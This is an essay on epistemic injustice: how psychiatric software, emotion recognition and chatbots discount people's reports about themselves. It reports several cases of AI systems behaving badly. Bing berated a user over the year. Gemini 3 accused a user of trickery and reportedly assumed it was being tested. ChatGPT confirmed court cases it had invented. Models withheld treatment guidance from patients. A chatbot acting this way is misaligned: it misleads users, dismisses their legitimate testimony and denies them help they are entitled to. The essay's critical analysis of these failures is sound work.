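People have the strongest claim to know their own minds when they report present experiences such as dizziness, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that they know even these as well as they think. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he describes sincerely denying that he is angry about doing the dishes while his wife sees the anger in his face, and he admits that she is usually right. He also says most people believe they see a wide area clearly. If they stare straight ahead and move a playing card in from the side, however, it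 has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can identify it. These examples of mild anger and peripheral vision give much less reason to doubt someone who reports severe pain, or dizziness that makes her sit down.

People know less about causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by guessing at a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. The customer may likewise be guessing when she blames the tablets. But she knows when the dizziness started and what else she did that day, and the assistant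 knows only what she has told it, so it has no special authority about the cause either.

Friends sometimes judge a person's traits better than the person does. Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) found that people were better judges of their own anxiousness, while their friends were better judges of qualities such as intelligence, where vanity biases self-assessment. People are even less reliable when they predict their own behaviour. In Nicholas Epley and David Dunning's *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), 83% of students expected to buy a daffodil in a coming charity sale, and on average they thought 56% of their fellow students would. Only 43% did, so the students would have predicted their own behaviour more accurately by applying their estimate for their peers to themselves.

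Disputes between people and software often mix these kinds of statement. The standard American diagnostic manual defines a depressive episode as at least five listed symptoms over two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. A man has great authority about whether he feels hopeless today, less about how well he has slept this month, and less still about whether his symptoms amount to an episode. He could describe each feeling correctly and still be wrong to say that he is not depressed.

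### When disagreement counts as a symptom

Digital phenotyping means inferring a person's mental or physical state from data their devices collect, such as location, calls, typing and heart rate. *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (Slack and Barclay, 2023) argues that digital phenotyping will make psychiatrists more likely to dismiss what patients say about themselves.

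Their argument starts with the word "objective", which enthusiasts use to contrast sensor data with patients' own reports. The sensor may be accurate, but somebody has to infer a state of mind from its data. If a man rarely charges his phone, software might attribute this to depression, when he is only lazy or has switched the phone off. Someone recovering from a broken leg goes out less and sees fewer people, which can look like withdrawal. The obvious remedy is to ask patients the reasons for their behaviour.

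Slack and Barclay think that asking patients often fails in psychiatry because psychiatric patients suffer especially severe credibility deficits. Research on care settings shows staff treating a patient's denial of illness, or reluctance to take medication, as part of the illness. An old diagnosis can also affect how staff interpret everything a patient does later. Andrew, who had a history of psychosis, reported no symptoms. A psychiatric ward still detained him after he was excessively polite and wore a suit to his grandmother's funeral, which staff took as a sign of grandiosity. In Munich, a psychiatrist recorded a delusion when a young patient truthfully said he was related to the Soviet leader of the day.

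Psychiatry also has no blood test or scan for depression or schizophrenia, so Slack and Barclay expect clinicians to overrate any tool that promises hard data. If a patient disputes the tool's output, the clinician can read the objection as a symptom, and so as further evidence that the software is right. This could lead to a wrong diagnosis or forced treatment. They worry most that a health service trying to save money might detain people based on sensor data without listening to them.

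The psychiatrist in the Munich case had good reason for doubt, since most psychiatric patients who claim to be related to a head of state are probably mistaken. His fault was to assume the claim was false when he could have checked. Slack and Barclay accept that sensor data will sometimes be right when the patient is wrong, and they deliberately leave open whose view should prevail. They ask clinicians to treat the data as one source among several and as a reason to start a conversation, never as sufficient grounds for detention or forced treatment. They also want patients to help design the tools. A review they cite found that only 4 of 132 studies of such technology in mental health care had substantially involved people with experience of mental illness.

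The effect of overruling a patient depends on whether the patient denies or reports suicidal feelings. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (McCradden, Hui and Buchman, 2022) describes two invented cases. In the first, a patient has agreed to let an app monitor social media posts for signs of suicide risk. After a day of grim news, the patient posts an article with a joke about jumping off the balcony. The app alerts the psychiatrist, who starts a compulsory assessment although the patient reports no suicidal feelings. In the second, a patient comes to an emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model rates the risk as low because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient elsewhere.

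McCradden and colleagues treat both cases as testimonial injustice, but overruling the patient is much harder to defend in the emergency case. First-person authority covers only sincere statements, and people who intend to kill themselves sometimes hide it, so the psychiatrist had reason to ask more about the joke, though hardly to compel an assessment. The patient in the emergency department was reporting distress they felt at the time. A low score might mean that patients with similar records rarely come to harm, but this patient could still be having the thoughts they reported.

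### Three users of a depression app

Some apps under development are designed to detect depression without asking the user anything. They compare the user's movements, messages and voice with those of people with confirmed depression, and issue a warning if the patterns match. In *Detecting your depression with your smartphone?*, Faissner, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) imagine three people who install such an app.

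Blake has been sad for more than two weeks, has stopped getting out of bed, and has begun to suspect depression when the app issues the same warning. Kay is in a painful conflict with a partner just before an important exam. Kay decides to see fewer people and study in the evenings until the exam is over, sleeps less as a result, and also gets a warning. Noa has felt hopeless and numb for several weeks but keeps up with friends and coursework, and gets no warning. Noa sees the experience as spiritual and as a chance to rethink life's priorities.

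Faissner and colleagues argue that the app misses Kay's and Noa's situations because it is built on a theory of illness that defines disorder as a departure from statistically normal functioning. Even perfectly representative data would not remove this bias. The app cannot register why Kay has withdrawn or what Noa's despair means to Noa. Faissner and colleagues expect hermeneutical injustice to follow, because users may come to understand themselves through a tool that leaves out context and meaning. They add that doctors may believe the app over the user, and that the concepts people with depression have developed for themselves may go unused.

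Kay agrees about being sad, anxious and short of sleep, so the app's warning does not contradict any feeling Kay reports. The app lacks Kay's reason for withdrawing, which Kay has good authority about because withdrawing was a decision. But Kay's confidence that everything will be fine after the exam is a prediction, so a warning that prompted a second look could be useful. Noa's case is riskier. If a doctor took the absence of a warning as evidence that Noa was well, the doctor would be overriding a report of present hopelessness, as the model did in the emergency department.

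These apps also depend on the kind of testimony they might replace, because they are trained to recognize depression using data from people whose diagnoses rested largely on what they told a clinician. An app can still be right when one user is wrong, because it draws on many people's reports. But its results cannot show that people's reports about their moods are generally unreliable without casting doubt on the diagnoses used to train it.

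### Data that support the patient

Sensor data can also help patients whom doctors have disbelieved. In *Ameliorating Epistemic Injustice with Digital Health Technologies* (2025), Lalumera imagines a university professor in her forties who spends unpredictably, is often fined for driving offences and has long struggled with deadlines. She reads about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adult women, recognises herself and asks for an assessment. The psychiatrist finds her test results average and her life too successful to fit the diagnosis. Years later, a newly validated app for adult ADHD records her impulsive spending, bouts of intense focus and long unproductive periods, and her therapist uses this evidence to diagnose her.

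Lalumera thinks two stereotypes counted against the professor. One is that patients have no expertise about illness. The other, more flattering, is that someone attractive, well paid and loved cannot really be suffering. The app helps because it observes her daily life instead of one appointment and presents her difficulties in terms her therapist already trusts.

The example is fictional, and Lalumera says that digital phenotyping in psychiatry is still more of a promise than a reliable instrument. The professor's account was as good before the app as after it, but it was given weight only once the app's data supported it. Another woman with the same difficulties, whose phone recorded nothing unusual, might find it harder to be believed than before the app existed. X-rays have the same effect for patients whose injuries do not show up on them. Few people would give up X-rays for that reason,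 but it is a reason for doctors not to treat an unremarkable result as proof that the patient is wrong.

Lalumera replies to critics such as Slack and Barclay that software silences patients only if clinicians give it absolute priority, which no test in medicine deserves. A test's priority should depend on its accuracy. A pregnancy test is about 99% accurate, so a doctor may reasonably believe it over a patient who says she is not pregnant. A physical examination for a torn knee cartilage is about 70% accurate and should not override the patient's history. Even when a test is highly accurate, the patient and clinician must choose the treatment together. She concludes that the emergency department in McCradden and colleagues' example was practising bad medicine, and that this does not make the software a bad tool.

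Slack and Barclay disagree with Lalumera less than they seem to. They claim that software will probably silence patients, given how psychiatry treats them now, not that it must. Lalumera answers on the level of principle, partly because there are few data on how clinicians use such tools. A test's accuracy is also not enough to decide whether it should take priority over a patient's account, because when a condition is rare, even an informative test can be wrong about most of the people it flags, as Epic's opioid model was. How far a clinician should believe a test over a patient depends on how common the condition is and on how often people with and without it would say what the patient says.

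### What a relapse alarm proves

The most quoted result in this field comes from *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D'Mello and colleagues, 2021), which analysed phone data from 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 healthy volunteers. The phones recorded movement, calls, texts, screen use and sleep, and participants answered short surveys and did a cognitive task. The software learned each person's usual pattern and looked for days when two kinds of data were abnormal at once. These double anomalies identified 89% of the people who relapsed (the sensitivity) and were absent in 75% of those who did not (the specificity).

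In the study, 60% of the people with such an alarm relapsed. However, the published counts imply that about 30% of all participants relapsed, which is a high rate. Nobody went into hospital, and most of the relapses were episodes in which a clinician noted worse symptoms or increased the patient's care. Other research puts relapse at up to 20% of patients a year, or roughly 5% in any three months. With a starting probability of 5%, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a patient with an alarm is relapsing:

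(0.05 × 0.89) / (0.05 × 0.89 + 0.95 × 0.25) = 0.16

About five alarms in six would be false. Suppose the clinician then rings the patient, who says she is not relapsing. Some people lose insight into their symptoms as they become ill, so assume that 60% of relapsing patients would deny relapsing, compared with 95% of well patients. The denial multiplies the odds of relapse by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and the probability falls to about 11%. These shares are invented, as are those in the table, which shows how the result changes with the share of relapsing patients who deny it.

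| Relapsing patients who deny it | Well patients who deny it | Chance of relapse after an alarm and a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 95% | 10.6% |
| 95% | 95% | 15.8% |
| 100% | 95% | 16.5% |

A clinician is right to ignore a patient's denial of relapse only if relapsing patients deny it as often as well patients do, as in the third row. Poor insight in some or even most patients does not justify ignoring it. It is also a mistake to read the denial itself as a symptom, as the last row shows. Nearly all well patients will deny that they are relapsing, so even if every relapsing patient did too, a denial would raise the probability of relapse by less than one percentage point. To treat the denial as evidence of relapse, the clinician would need some further sign, such as a bizarre explanation from the patient.

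The phone call is also worthwhile because the patient may agree with the alarm. On the middle assumption, 40% of relapsing patients and 5% of well patients would say they are getting worse. That answer would raise the probability of relapse from 16% to 60%, much more than the alarm did.

The calculation treats the alarm and the denial as independent evidence. Henson and colleagues suggest that they may not be, since patients nearing a relapse may describe their symptoms differently, and a gap between survey answers and sensor data could therefore itself be a warning. If so, an alarm followed by a denial would deserve more concern than the table indicates. They did not test this, and they based the suggestion partly on how few anomalies the surveys produced, which could simply be because sensors run all the time and people answer surveys only occasionally.

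The alarm may also be weaker than the 2021 figures imply. Some of the same researchers followed up with *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* (Cohen, Naslund and colleagues, 2023), a study of 76 patients and 56 healthy volunteers in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. They counted only 13 of 188 anomalies, or 7%, as correct predictions. The reported sensitivity of 0.6% doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier 89%, because Cohen and colleagues counted tens of thousands of individual data points rather than people.

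A fairer comparison is how many times as common the warning sign was with a relapse as without one. This ratio was about 3.6 in the first study (89% against 25%) and 2.1 in the follow-up. A ratio of 2.1 would raise a 5% risk to only 10%. Reviewers have described the field very differently. Bufano, Laurino and colleagues (2023) write in *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders* that phones and wristbands have made it possible to predict relapse "very effectively". *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, a 2024 review, concludes from the follow-up's low sensitivity that such models need more biometric or clinical data.

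### Agreeing in advance whom to believe

Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care*, interviewed 102 people about tools of this kind: 20 adolescents, 20 of their caregivers, 20 clinicians, 21 developers and 21 scholars of ethics, law and policy. Privacy was the most common concern, raised by 86%. Harm to patients came up in 64% of interviews, and 18 caregivers but only 4 adolescents mentioned it.

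Some of the scholars and clinicians raised epistemic injustice directly, worrying that clinicians would discount patients' experience in favour of data, particularly in mental health, where self-reports already meet with suspicion. Clinicians also thought that patients who expect a device to report their condition might gradually become less able to describe it themselves. Caregivers said that a parent's sense of how a child is doing should count at least as much as sensor data. That would protect the parent's testimony, but the parent's account and the sensor data could then both contradict the adolescent's own account.

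The interviews took place in 2023, after participants had watched a 90-second explanatory video, so many were probably reacting to an idea rather than a tool they had used. The interviews do not measure how often clinicians overrule patients. Their main practical result is a proposal by Kostick-Quenet and colleagues that the patient, family and clinician draw up a "road map" before monitoring begins. It would state what the device will measure, what result will prompt action, and what they will do if the data conflict with the patient's account. If a wearable indicates stress and the patient reports feeling calm, they would discuss device error, circumstances and symptoms the patient may not have noticed, without assuming that the device or the patient is right.

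A road map could be especially useful for people who know that they lose insight when they relapse. While well, a woman might agree that the clinic should ring her sister if her phone raises an alarm but she insists she is fine. The clinic would then be relying on her earlier statement to overrule her present one. This works only if staff honour the agreement, and Slack and Barclay cite research in which staff ignored instructions patients had written while well.

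### Reading emotions from faces and voices

Emotion recognition software measures facial movements, tone of voice or heart rate and assigns a label such as anger or joy. The label is a bolder claim than a relapse alarm because it describes what someone is feeling now, where first-person authority is strongest.

The evidence that outward signs directly reveal emotions is poor. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. If people were angry 5% of the time and scowled during 30% of those moments and 10% of all others, only about one scowl in seven would indicate anger. Software that labelled every scowl as anger would then usually be wrong, even if it detected scowls perfectly.

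Kostick-Quenet and colleagues draw on Barrett's theory that the brain constructs each emotion from past experience, culture and the present situation, so the same smile can mean joy, embarrassment or compliance. Some of the scholars they interviewed added that developers train emotion-recognition systems on data that people have labelled by hand. A high accuracy score may therefore measure only how well the software matches onlookers' judgments of a face, not how well it identifies what the person felt. Schwitzgebel's wife may well read his face better than he reads his own mind, but she has known him for years and can see the situation he is reacting to.

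Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the weak scientific basis for these systems, noting that expressions of emotion vary between cultures and situations, and even within one person. It also cites the power that employers and teachers have over the people they might monitor. An employee is in a weak position to insist that she is not frustrated when her manager has seen a report that she is.

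The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, it does not cover software that infers emotion from what someone has written. The medical exception is narrow under the guidelines. A clinic may use emotion recognition in treatment, but an employer may not use it to monitor staff for burnout or depression. A call centre may not analyse its workers' voices for anger but may still analyse its customers'. The Act treats emotion recognition outside the banned settings as high-risk, and the stricter duties for that category do not apply yet.

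The exclusion of text matters for chatbots because a typed conversation gives them little else to interpret. When OpenAI admitted that an earlier version of ChatGPT made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions, it was describing inferences from text. If the pharmacy's assistant tells the dizzy customer that she sounds anxious, it is guessing at her feelings from a few typed sentences.

### When a chatbot will not accept what someone believes

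People are also normally authorities on their own beliefs. If a man sincerely says he believes that humans use only 10% of their brains, a hearer can be nearly sure that he believes it, even though it is false.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions in 13 kinds of task. In one kind, the user states a belief and then asks the model whether he or she holds it. The correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

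According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the study, models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. They corrected the user's facts instead. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). When asked what fraction of the brain the user believes people use, ChatGPT explained that the 10% figure is a myth.

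The strangeness of the question does not seem to explain why the models do worse with users' own false beliefs. People rarely ask what they themselves believe just after saying it, so a model might reasonably treat this as a question about whether the belief is true. But it is just as strange to ask what Mary believes just after saying that she believes it, and on third-person questions of this kind the newer models' accuracy dropped by only 1.6% when the belief was false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found a similar gap in a different set of 15 models, which confirmed false beliefs 80.7% of the time when they belonged to someone else and 54.4% when they belonged to the user.

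The newer models therefore handle other people's false beliefs well enough. They fail mainly when the believer is the user, perhaps because developers have trained them to correct users' mistakes, though these results do not establish the cause. It is also unclear whether the models are rejecting the user's report of the belief or answering a different question. In either case, they fail to acknowledge what the user has said about their own mind.

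The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages may not describe the chatbots people use now. Zou reported that models designed for reasoning still had the problem, so better reasoning alone may not remove it. He also warns against one possible remedy, which is for a model to build a picture of each user to understand them better. The model may fill gaps in that picture with stereotypes, which would then become a new basis for discounting what users say about themselves.

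Readers can confuse the two questions as easily as models do. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, a summary for journalists, reported that the models had failed to correct users' false beliefs, almost the opposite of what the researchers found. It added that challenging such beliefs can be crucial in mental health care, which is true, but a therapist first has to know what the patient believes.

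A chatbot can acknowledge a belief without endorsing it, so acknowledging it need not reinforce a delusion. If the pharmacy's customer writes that she believes the tablets are poisoning her, the assistant can accept that she believes this and still tell her that a side effect is more likely and that a pharmacist should check.

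## How much credence a better-informed system owes a less-informed person

The pharmacy's night-time assistant has probably learned more pharmacology than any of the chain's customers. If it is right more often than they are, why should anything they tell it change its answer?

### The argument from superiority

The case for ignoring customers is harder to dismiss than it sounds. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of yes-or-no questions about medicines right, customers get 70% right, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and 89% of the time it is the assistant:

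(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.89

On these figures, an assistant that always kept its own answer would do better than one that sometimes deferred to the customer. Nobody thinks a calculator's answer should change because a shopper got a different total. Giving customers' word more weight would be courteous, but they would get worse advice.

Even so, the disagreement lowers the assistant's confidence from 95% to 89%, which more than doubles the chance that it is wrong. The drop is too small to change the answer, but it may justify checking the answer when a mistake would be dangerous.

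The 95% is also an average over questions about medicines, but customers mostly dispute other things, such as when they took a tablet or what the label on the box says. Suppose a customer is right about these things 97% of the time and the assistant's guesses are right 60% of the time. By the same formula, the assistant is right in only 4% of their disagreements. Being better informed in general therefore doesn't justify favoring the assistant's view on a particular point.

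The customer may also have evidence that the assistant lacks. A specialist who has read every paper on blood pressure cannot learn from them whether her patient fainted this morning. Her expertise is a reason to want the patient's account, because she can do more with it than the patient can. The comparison with the calculator fails here too, because a shopper who says that the till scanned the milk twice is disputing what was entered, not how it was added up.

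People also cannot see how reliable a system is on the point in dispute. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, discuss the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. The court penalised the lawyers, who should have looked the decisions up. The people who questioned the decisions were right, even though ChatGPT was the better-read party. Karnatak and colleagues use the term "misinformed deference" for relying on a system because of misleading signs of reliability. They cite research by Xiong and colleagues showing that models often state near-certain confidence in their answers, regardless of how accurate the answers are.

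The argument from superiority is sound when someone disputes general knowledge without offering new evidence. If a man insists that people use only 10% of their brains, a chatbot should not change its answer much. Its accuracy justifies its conclusion about brains, but does not justify mocking him or refusing to hear his reasons. On Crawford's account of recognition, he could reasonably object to either.

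### An event after the training data ends

A language model's built-in knowledge stops at the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. Suppose that several months after that date, a customer tells a pharmacy's AI assistant that the manufacturer recalled her tablets on Monday, and the assistant cannot look up the recall.

Let the probability of such a recall be 2% before she says anything. Suppose customers like her would report a recall 90% of the time if there had been one, and 1% of the time if there had not, perhaps because they had confused two brands. Bayes' rule then gives:

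(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65

If the assistant assumes that 20% of customers would report a recall that never happened, the result is very different:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.08

The figures are invented, but they show how much the likelihood of the recall depends on an assumption about other people's honesty and care. The recall is more likely than not under the first assumption but looks like a rumour under the second.

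The assistant has also never heard of the recall, but this is not evidence against it, because the training text would contain nothing about Monday's recall whether or not it happened. The lack of any mention therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. It would be evidence against the recall only if a real recall would probably have appeared in the text. Suppose the assistant overlooks this and treats Monday's recall like an old one, which the training text would mention 95% of the time. The lack of a mention then lowers the starting probability from 2% to 0.1%, and her report raises it to only 8%. The suspicious assistant reached the same figure, although this one gave her report its full weight.

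The same reasoning applies to a search that finds nothing. If the official list shows 90% of recalls by the time the assistant checks it, an empty result should lower the probability of a recall from 65% to 16%. If the list is updated once a month, an empty result should lower it much less.

The assistant can still doubt some of what it hears. If the customer reported something with a starting probability of 1 in 100,000, equally strong testimony would raise that probability to only about 0.1%.

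### Models that disputed the date

The best-known failures of this kind involve the current date. *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes screenshots from February 2023, when Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. A user asked when the new *Avatar* film was showing in Blackpool, and Bing replied that it would not come out until 16 December 2022. Bing gave the current date as 12 February 2023, "which is before December 16, 2022", but then said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022. When the user said that his phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or that he had changed its settings. It told him, "You are wasting my time and yours", and invited him to admit his mistake and apologise.

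Microsoft told Pringle that it expected errors during a preview, but it gave no cause for this one. Ignorance of the date cannot be the whole explanation, because Bing had stated the date correctly a few lines earlier, and The Decoder reported that it also gave the right date when asked directly. Bing seems to have put two dates in the wrong order and then defended the mistake against a man who could check the date himself.

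A faulty phone was a possible explanation but a poor one. If a model is 99.9% sure that the year is 2022, and one phone in 10,000 shows the wrong year, an honest user's report that his phone shows 2023 should make the model 91% sure that it is 2023. The figure falls to about 9% if one user in a hundred would invent the reading as a joke, which could justify some suspicion. But the model should not start out 99.9% sure. People always use a model after its training data ends, often for years, so it should expect the current date to be later than anything it has read.

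In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 wrongly disbelieved the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about what year it was. He was trying the model a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*, it insisted that the year was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it. News articles, images and screenshots of Google searches did not change its answer. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* attributes the error to training data that ran only through 2024 and to the model's initial lack of internet access. Once it could look things up, it accepted the date and apologised.

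Gemini therefore accepted from its own search much the same evidence it had rejected from Karpathy. It is reasonable to trust a live search somewhat more, since a user can forge a screenshot but cannot easily forge search results. But few people would forge a whole set of news stories to mislead a chatbot about the year.

Distrust of users cannot be the only cause either, because the model also doubted its own search results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, gives examples from the reasoning summaries that Gemini 3 Pro shows users. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but it reasoned that the 2026 news stories it had found suggested "alternate reality or satire". In another example, it took the current date in its instructions as further evidence that somebody was testing it with an imaginary scenario. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid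 and Contaminated* likewise reports that the model often assumed it was in a test and that everything around it was fabricated.

These posts rest on a few users' examples, and most of the answers in the first post were reasonable in the end. Still, the posts suggest why evidence had so little effect. If a model suspects that its surroundings are staged, every news story and screenshot fits that suspicion as well as it fits the truth, so none can count against the suspicion. One commenter guessed, without offering evidence, that the suspicion was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which someone plants text to take control of a model.

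Users had reported similar trouble with the previous model in a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. One shared a picture from his security camera, and the model told him that the year on it was wrong. He played along and eventually convinced it that he was sending information from 2025 to a model in April 2024. Others noticed that Gemini's public website gave the right date while Google's site for developers did not. Someone explained in a reply that the public version had tools for looking things up.

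A clock or a search tool is the obvious fix for disputes about the date, though the example of the date in the instructions shows that it can fail. It would help less with the many things no search can confirm, such as what the customer's doctor told her on Tuesday. These models would apparently have doubted anyone who told them the date, so Fricker would not call this testimonial injustice, even though the users received far less credence than they were due.

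### What a hearer owes a speaker

Fricker's answer is testimonial justice, the virtue of correcting for one's own prejudice. A hearer who suspects that prejudice has lowered her estimate of a speaker's credibility should raise it to what it would otherwise have been. If she cannot tell how much to raise it, she can hold her judgement more tentatively, suspend it, or look for more evidence.

In *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, Carmona (2022) points to two difficulties that other philosophers have raised: noticing that a judgement is unjust and knowing how much to correct it. The second is easier to overcome in software than in people. An auditor who measured how often customers report recalls that never happened could tell the developer that the assistant assumes a rate of 20% when the true rate is 1%. Asking the model to correct itself is less promising, since a similar instruction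 in Arnold and colleagues' experiment led one model to set aside most reports from every group.

Carmona objects that Fricker leaves the hearer to make the correction alone, and proposes that the hearer should talk to the speaker instead. In her example, a physics teacher, Magan, hears a group presentation and feels that Neetu, the only girl in the class, has not grasped the project as a whole. He has an unexamined belief that girls are not really interested in physics. Before marking her down, he asks her a question that only someone who understood the whole project could answer. She answers it well, and he sees that he had misjudged her. He did not need to suspect himself of prejudice to ask the question, since a teacher who just wanted to be able to justify his marks would have asked it too. The method would also have corrected a teacher who was careless rather than prejudiced.

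The recall example shows how much asking a question can help correct the assistant's judgment of a customer's report. Suppose the assistant asks for the batch number on the recall notice, and 70% of customers who report a real recall can give it, compared with 5% of those who are mistaken.

| Share of customers the assistant thinks would report a false recall | After her report | If she gives the number | If she cannot |
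|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% | 37% |
| 20% | 8% | 56% | 3% |

An assistant that wrongly assumes 20% would still end up thinking the recall more likely than not, even if nobody had discovered its error. The error can still do harm, most of all when the customer has thrown the notice away. Questions also take effort to answer, and asking only some groups for proof would itself be unfair. To avoid this, Magan decides to question every student who presents in a team.

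A question can also help someone who lacks the words for what has happened to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a second virtue in Fricker's account, hermeneutical justice, which requires the hearer to consider that a speaker may sound confused because the shared vocabulary lacks words for her experience. With time and patience, the hearer can help her find them. An assistant that treated every halting message as unreliable would miss these cases.

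Carmona also describes an injustice she calls testimonial void, in which a speaker withholds information from someone on the faulty assumption that they could do nothing useful with it. In *The Godfather*, Michael Corleone stops telling his wife Kay about the family business once he runs it, although she had no trouble understanding such matters before. Fricker's virtue cannot correct this injustice, because the speaker commits it without misjudging the credibility of anything Kay said.

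A chatbot can do something similar to patients. Karnatak and colleagues report results from IatroBench, a test by Gringras (2026) that presented 22 medical scenarios either as a patient's question or as a doctor's consultation, with the same clinical facts. The five models gave the doctor more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for reducing a drug safely, while a patient with the same problem got only a referral. The models may have accepted every fact the patient gave, so this is evidence of withholding rather than disbelief. A model may have some reason to tell doctors more, since they are better placed to use the details, but that reason is weak here because the scenarios involved people who could not get ordinary care or had already tried it without success.

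The insult of being disbelieved is separate from the loss of information. Allan Hazlett's *On the Special Insult of Refusing Testimony* (2017) discusses this insult, following Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that not to be believed is an insult and may be an injury. Someone who tells a friend that some tablets have been recalled is asking him to take her word for it. If he replies that she must be confused, he is questioning her competence. If he says that he threw out the same tablets last year after a false rumour, he is doubting the claim and giving her a reason she can answer. A system that explains its doubt can often avoid questioning the user's competence or honesty, but not always, because the doubt sometimes rests on the user's own record.

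In *The Right to Know* (2021), Lani Watson treats such matters as epistemic rights, meaning rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. These rights can protect people who pass on information as well as people who receive it. Pozzi uses Watson's work to argue that doctors must seek information from patients. A right to be heard requires that what a person says can reach whoever makes the decision, though it doesn't require that the person be believed. The pharmacy's assistant would not meet this requirement if it deleted reports of side effects, however sympathetically it listened to them.

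### Whether moral stakes change belief or only conduct

Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong a person even if the believer never acts on it. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine someone who has been sober for eight months after a long struggle with alcohol. At a reception, a guest spills wine on her sleeve. When she gets home, her spouse smells the wine, and she can see that her spouse thinks she has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder hold that the belief itself wrongs her, and that she could reasonably want an apology for it.

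They explain this partly by moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. The smell of wine might justify believing that a stranger had been drinking, but the spouse needs more evidence because the belief would hurt someone who has worked so hard. Critics such as Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), reply that evidence alone should settle what to believe. On that view, the spouse's mistake, if there was one, was to overrate the smell of wine and overlook eight months of sobriety. Moral stakes would still affect what the spouse ought to say and whether to ask first.

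Most defenders of moral encroachment apply it to outright belief but not to degrees of belief. They can say that the spouse may think a relapse 60% likely but must not conclude that it happened. James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson argue in *Belief, Credence, and Moral Encroachment* (2021) that this compromise is unstable. They hold that the main arguments for letting moral stakes affect belief apply equally to degrees of belief, so one must accept moral encroachment on both or on neither.

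A practical reason for AI systems to keep moral stakes out of the estimate is that other people rely on it. Suppose the assistant raised the probability of a recall from 65% to 80% to avoid slighting the customer. A pharmacist who read 80% in the record would take it as information about the tablets and might withdraw them from other patients. The assistant would do better to record 65% and treat the customer well by asking her for details and arranging a check. How sure it must be before it acts can then depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

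Basu and Schroeder's example is still an objection to this answer. The spouse may say nothing and behave impeccably, and the look alone is enough to wrong their partner. The objection has less force against an AI assistant, because a customer encounters only what it writes or does. It regains some force when a system writes its estimate into a record. A note that a patient is probably exaggerating may affect how every later reader treats her, and by then it hardly matters whether the wrong lies in the belief or in the conduct. Both sides can agree that when disbelief would do serious harm, a hearer should be slower to treat the question as settled.

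### The recall handled badly and well

These accounts have different requirements, but a system could meet most of them by asking people questions before contradicting them, explaining why it doubts them, letting their answers change its conclusions, and ignoring signs of identity that have no bearing on reliability.

Suppose the customer writes that the manufacturer recalled her blood pressure tablets on Monday, and asks whether to take tonight's. A bad assistant tells her that there is no recall and that health rumours spread quickly online. She answers that she has the recall letter in front of her. The assistant replies that fraudsters often send such letters, that it understands how worrying this must be, and that she should take her tablet as usual.

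The assistant had no grounds for saying that there was no recall, and it then explained away the letter without asking what was in it. Some of its response was reasonable, since fraudulent letters exist. But its sympathy made matters worse, because it treated her report as a symptom of worry.

A better assistant tells her that its information ends several months before Monday, so it can neither confirm nor rule out a recall. It asks for the batch numbers in the letter and on her box. If they match, it says that the recall probably covers her tablets, warns her not to stop a blood pressure drug without advice, and connects her to the pharmacist on call. If the letter concerns a different strength, it tells her that her tablets seem unaffected, explains why, and still offers to connect her to the pharmacist.

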